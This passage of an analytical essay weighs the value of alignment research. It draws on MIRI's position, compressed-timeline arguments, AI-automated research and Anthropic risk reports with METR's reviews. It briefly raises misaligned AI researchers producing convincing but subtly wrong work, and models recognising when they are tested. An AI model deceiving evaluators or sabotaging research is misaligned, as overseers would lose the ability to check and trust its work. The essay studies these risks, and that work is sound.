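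At the opposite extreme, *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) sets out the position of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which expects superintelligence built with anything like current methods to cause human extinction. In the formula, M is then close to one, which seems to make alignment research extremely valuable. But the institute also thinks the field is nowhere near a solution, so R is close to zero for research done on the present timetable. Its main recommendation is an aggressive policy response to keep anyone from building such systems. People who believe the risk is very large may therefore still favour other work over alignment research.

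### Running out of time

MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate the pressure of fast progress by imagining the years from 1925 to 2025 compressed into ten. The Manhattan Project would begin three months before the bombing of Hiroshima. The Cuban Missile Crisis would last 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that a decision made within 24 hours would have been quite different and much riskier.

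Technology would speed up in this world, but people, including alignment researchers, would still think and work at their usual pace. Suppose researchers need two years to find a flaw in a training method, develop a better one and test it. At today's pace, the models they set out to fix would be two years out of date by then. If AI progress were ten times as fast, those models would be out of date by the equivalent of 20 years of progress at today's pace, and the new method might no longer apply.

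AI could do much of the alignment research too. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that, on the trends of early 2025, the amount of research AI could do would keep growing at least 25-fold a year after matching the human total. Lower running costs account for a factor of ten and additional chips for the other 2.5. If even a small part of this effort went into alignment, it would far exceed all the alignment research people have done so far. R might then be higher in a fast transition than in a slow one.

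Somebody has to judge the results, and that is difficult. A new algorithm for multiplying numbers comes with a proof that a computer can check, but nothing comparable shows that a model will behave well in untested situations. If the AI systems doing the research were misaligned, they might produce convincing work that was subtly wrong. The 60% score in *TASTE* also suggests that models are still worse than experienced researchers at choosing between proposals for safety research. The most valuable work to do beforehand is probably work that lets people trust and check AI's contribution later, including better tests for deception and training methods that are easier to audit. A detailed solution for one of today's models is more likely to be obsolete by the time it is needed.

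### How the case changes as AI grows stronger

Developers have begun to publish estimates of the risk from misalignment. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, judged the risk from the company's summer 2025 models to be very low but not fully negligible. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) raised the rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings to low. It lists as limitations that dangerous abilities and tendencies could change suddenly as models grow, and that models may recognize tests more often than Anthropic believes.

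Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, gave METR's opinion of that rating. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because its models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They put much less weight on its safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would have detected a higher risk. The review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it removed nothing.

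The reason for the low rating matters because M is the product of three chances: that a model has seriously harmful tendencies, that it is capable enough to act on them, and that people fail to stop it. If these were 10%, 1% and 50%, M would be 0.05%. If models then improved until the second chance was 80%, M would rise to 4%, even though alignment and monitoring were no worse. To bring M back to 0.05%, developers would have to make the product of the other two chances 80 times smaller.

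Today's low risk is therefore weak evidence that alignment research is unnecessary. It would be stronger evidence if the risk were low because of training methods that had been shown to work on increasingly capable models. As long as the risk is low because of what models can't do, each improvement in their abilities reduces the safety margin and makes alignment work more valuable, even if forecasts of economic growth don't change.

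METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), for which Anthropic shared extensive non-public data, agreed that catastrophic risks from the company's models as of mid-July were low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. If they had, AI's limited abilities could stop keeping the risk low before alignment researchers have had the time they need.
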